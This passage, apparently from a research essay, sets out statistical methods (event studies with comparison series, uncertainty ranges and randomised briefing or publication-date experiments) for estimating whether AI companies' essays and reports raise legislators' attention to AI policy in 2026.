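| Slowing AI, Y | 20, 18, 23, 17, 18 | 23, 19, 22, 19, 21 | 44, 38, 30, 26, 22 |
| AI and hacking, Z | 15, 17, 16, 14, 18 | 15, 17, 16, 18, 14 | 34, 28, 22, 18, 18 |
| Difference, Y − Z | 5, 1, 7, 3, 0 | 8, 2, 6, 1, 7 | 10, 10, 8, 8, 4 |

Before the essay, legislators made an average of 20 statements a day about slowing AI, so a simple forecast for the five days is 100. They made 160, and a company's communications department would probably report the excess of 60.

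The team uses the comparison series to estimate how much of the excess of 60 was due to the incident. Legislators averaged 16 statements a day about hacking before that Monday, which gives a forecast of 80 for the five days, but they made 120. The team therefore sets Ŷ(t) = Z(t) + D, where Z(t) is the comparison series on day t and D is the average gap between the two series before that Monday, which is 4. The expected numbers are then 38, 32, 26, 22 and 22, a total of 140, and the excess attributable to the essay falls from 60 to 20.

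The range of uncertainty depends on how much the gap normally moves from day to day:

R = 2.26 · s · √(k + k²/n)

R is the distance from the estimate to each end of its 95 percent range, s is the standard deviation of the daily gap before the essay (2.94), n is the number of days before it (10), k is the number of days studied (5), and 2.26 is the standard multiplier for ten observations. R is about 18, so the essay probably produced between 2 and 38 extra statements. The same formula gives the uncorrected estimate of 60 a range of 47 to 73. That range is narrower, even though the estimate is wrong, because the formula accounts for day-to-day noise but not for the error of ignoring the hospital.

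Even the excess of 20 is correct only if the incident added the same number of statements to both series. It may instead have raised both by the same proportion. Statements about hacking rose by half, and if the incident also raised statements about slowing AI by half, the forecast is 150 and the excess only 10. The formula also treats each day as independent, but legislators who talk about something on Tuesday often do so again on Wednesday, so the true range is wider and may well include zero. A simple check is to repeat the calculation on 50 ordinary weeks without an essay. If six of them showed an excess of 20 or more, then 20 would be unremarkable.

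### Choosing the comparison

In *Are We in Control?*, Manca, Mackay and Lewsey (2026) tested several ways of using a comparison group on simulated data with a known effect. Subtracting one series from the other and modelling the difference was among the most reliable methods, and it worked best when the model also let the difference follow a smooth curve over time. That would help if, for example, interest in slowing AI had been growing faster than interest in hacking for months before the essay.

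Ten days of history is too little for a real study. *Triggered* (2026), which examines how outside events affect online extremist groups, fits its forecast to the 11 weeks before each event and also uses values from 23 weeks and a year earlier. A team studying Congress would want the year-earlier values to account for recesses and elections. The team could also select from several comparison series, favouring those that moved with the target before the event, as *Inferring causal impact using Bayesian structural time-series models* (2015) does.

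Event studies are common in finance, but Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu (2025) show in *Causal Inference in Financial Event Studies* that the usual forecasts go wrong in turbulent periods, over long stretches of time and when the timing of events depends on market conditions. They re-examined a study of firms with political connections to the Treasury Secretary who was announced during the 2008 financial crisis. The original estimates suggested that these connections were very valuable, but the effect disappeared when the forecast came from a better-matched group of firms.

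September 2026 was a similarly turbulent period for AI policy. A forecast from the weeks before Amodei's essay would be poor, because attention in Congress had already jumped after Coxon's resignation. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu treat estimates for a single firm's event as case studies and would trust an average over many events more. It seems right to treat an estimate of any one essay's effect as a case study too.

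### Randomising the coverage or the briefing

Randomisation would remove most of these difficulties. Following the design of King and colleagues, a team could ask willing outlets to each prepare an article about the same company document, such as a safety framework that is not urgent news, and flip a coin to decide which of two consecutive weeks the articles run in. The team would then count legislators' statements on the subject in both weeks.

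The experiment would be slow. King and colleagues needed 35 experiments to reach a statistically significant result, which took three years of preparation and another 18 months. They avoided weeks when they could foresee big news, so their result applies to quiet weeks. Page views of the articles fell by about 96 percent between the first day and the sixth, which suggests that a team should look for effects within days. Small outlets may never reach members of Congress, so state legislatures and local papers would be a better place to try it. The experiment would measure the effect of coverage, but not whether the company could have obtained that coverage itself.

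A company could measure the effect more directly by randomising its publication dates. Many executive essays are not urgent, so the company could choose between two possible weeks for each one by coin flip and publish the schedule afterwards. It would have little commercial reason to let outsiders analyse the results, but a company that has already admitted outside evaluators might agree.

The other option is to randomise what legislators receive. The Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise* describes an experiment in which the political scientist Adam Zelizer met about 75 members of a southern state legislature. He briefed each legislator on four bills chosen at random from 16 real ones, so he could compare the positions of legislators who had and had not been briefed on the same bill. To test company messages, a nonpartisan group could brief two equal groups of legislators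 on an argument for, say, compulsory outside testing. One group would hear that "Anthropic argues" for it and the other that "some AI developers argue" for it. Both statements are true, so nobody would be deceived. A third group would get a briefing on an unrelated subject.

An email experiment would reach more people. Schiff and Schiff emailed legislators and counted whether they clicked on a story or fact sheet, or signed up for or attended a webinar. Compared with an email that only described the sender, emails with narratives raised engagement by 34 percent, and emails with expert information raised it by 28 percent. Suppose, hypothetically, that 7,300 state legislators were split into three equal groups, and that 12 percent engaged when the email named the company and 10 percent when it did not. The 95 percent confidence interval for that two-point difference would run from about 0.2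 to 3.8 points, which barely excludes zero. If the 535 members of Congress were split into two groups, the margin of error would be about five points either way, too large to detect the same difference.

A click is weak evidence of policy attention, so the team should also follow the offices for a year and record whether their legislators mention the subject in public. Legislators in the same chamber talk to each other, however, so information would gradually spread between the groups.

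### What could go wrong

Companies may publish when interest is already high. The regression therefore controls for earlier attention and earlier news, and the event study can show whether mentions were rising before the essay. If they were, the forecast has to include that rise. Companies sometimes brief reporters before publication, so the team should end the "before" period a few days early. If an executive correctly predicts that interest is about to rise and publishes just in time, these steps won't correct for it, and only randomising the publication date would.

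Shared events are harder to handle. The comparison series worked in the invented example because the incident concerned hacking and the essay did not. Amodei's September 2026 essay discussed the attack on Hugging Face at length, so it could have raised the number of statements about hacking too, and subtracting them would remove part of the essay's effect. Using another country's parliament as the comparison would not solve this, since an online essay is available to every parliament on the same day. When an essay and an event share both a date and a subject, the team should report that it cannot separate their effects.

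There are also very few major essays. In the example, one essay gave a range of 18 statements either way. Averaging the estimates from similar essays divides that range by the square root of their number, so the team would need about 14 essays to bring it below 5. Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg have published perhaps ten of that prominence since 2024, and several came out in the same weeks as other big news. Smaller posts add cases but probably have smaller effects, so the only real solution is to wait for more major essays.

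A company that publishes an essay may also send its lobbyists to Congress that week, and the essay's estimated effect would then include the effect of the lobbying. Private lobbying leaves little text, and lobbying filings cover three months at a time, which is too coarse to separate the two effects in weekly data. The team could, however, leave out the quarters in which a company's lobbying spending jumped.

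Regulators' records are somewhat better. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected 2,664 public comments on 40 potential American AI regulations and used software to extract the sources commenters cited, formally or in passing. A team could search such citations for company reports and see who brought them to the regulator. Tran and colleagues conclude that their findings complicate the idea that comments alone let industry control the information regulators see. Private conversations, such as those over dinner, can be traced only through testimony or leaked notes.

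Vocabulary will keep changing, as it did with Altman's move to "superintelligence" and the federal order to say "super intelligence". Coding passages by meaning instead of by keyword avoids the worst of this problem, but a language model can still learn to associate a frame with the words of one period. Every six months, people should code a fresh sample of passages, and the team should compare the model's error rate on it with the previous one. If the errors have changed, part of any trend is a measurement artefact.

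### Results that would count against an effect

The team should decide beforehand on the smallest effect that would matter, such as five extra statements in the week after a major essay. If the average over many essays were 1, with a confidence interval from −2 to 4, that would be good evidence against an effect that large. An average of 1 with an interval from −17 to 19 would only mean that the study was too small to tell, though critics and defenders of the companies would both be tempted to misread it.

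Several other results would weaken the case for influence. Company phrases might reach legislators no more often than matched phrases from academics. Mentions might already be rising before publication and keep rising at the same rate afterward. In the regression, policy attention might predict company publications better than the publications predict policy attention. In the briefing experiment, legislators might ignore a company's argument as often as an email on an unrelated subject. None of these results would be conclusive alone, since a company can change the subject of debate without supplying its words, but together they would make it hard to believe that company publications direct policy attention.

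A lack of new laws should not count as evidence against an effect on attention. A rise in attention should count as a success for the company only after checking what legislators said. If an essay about danger led senators to propose a ban on superintelligence, the excess in the event study would be large and positive, even though the company did not want the ban.
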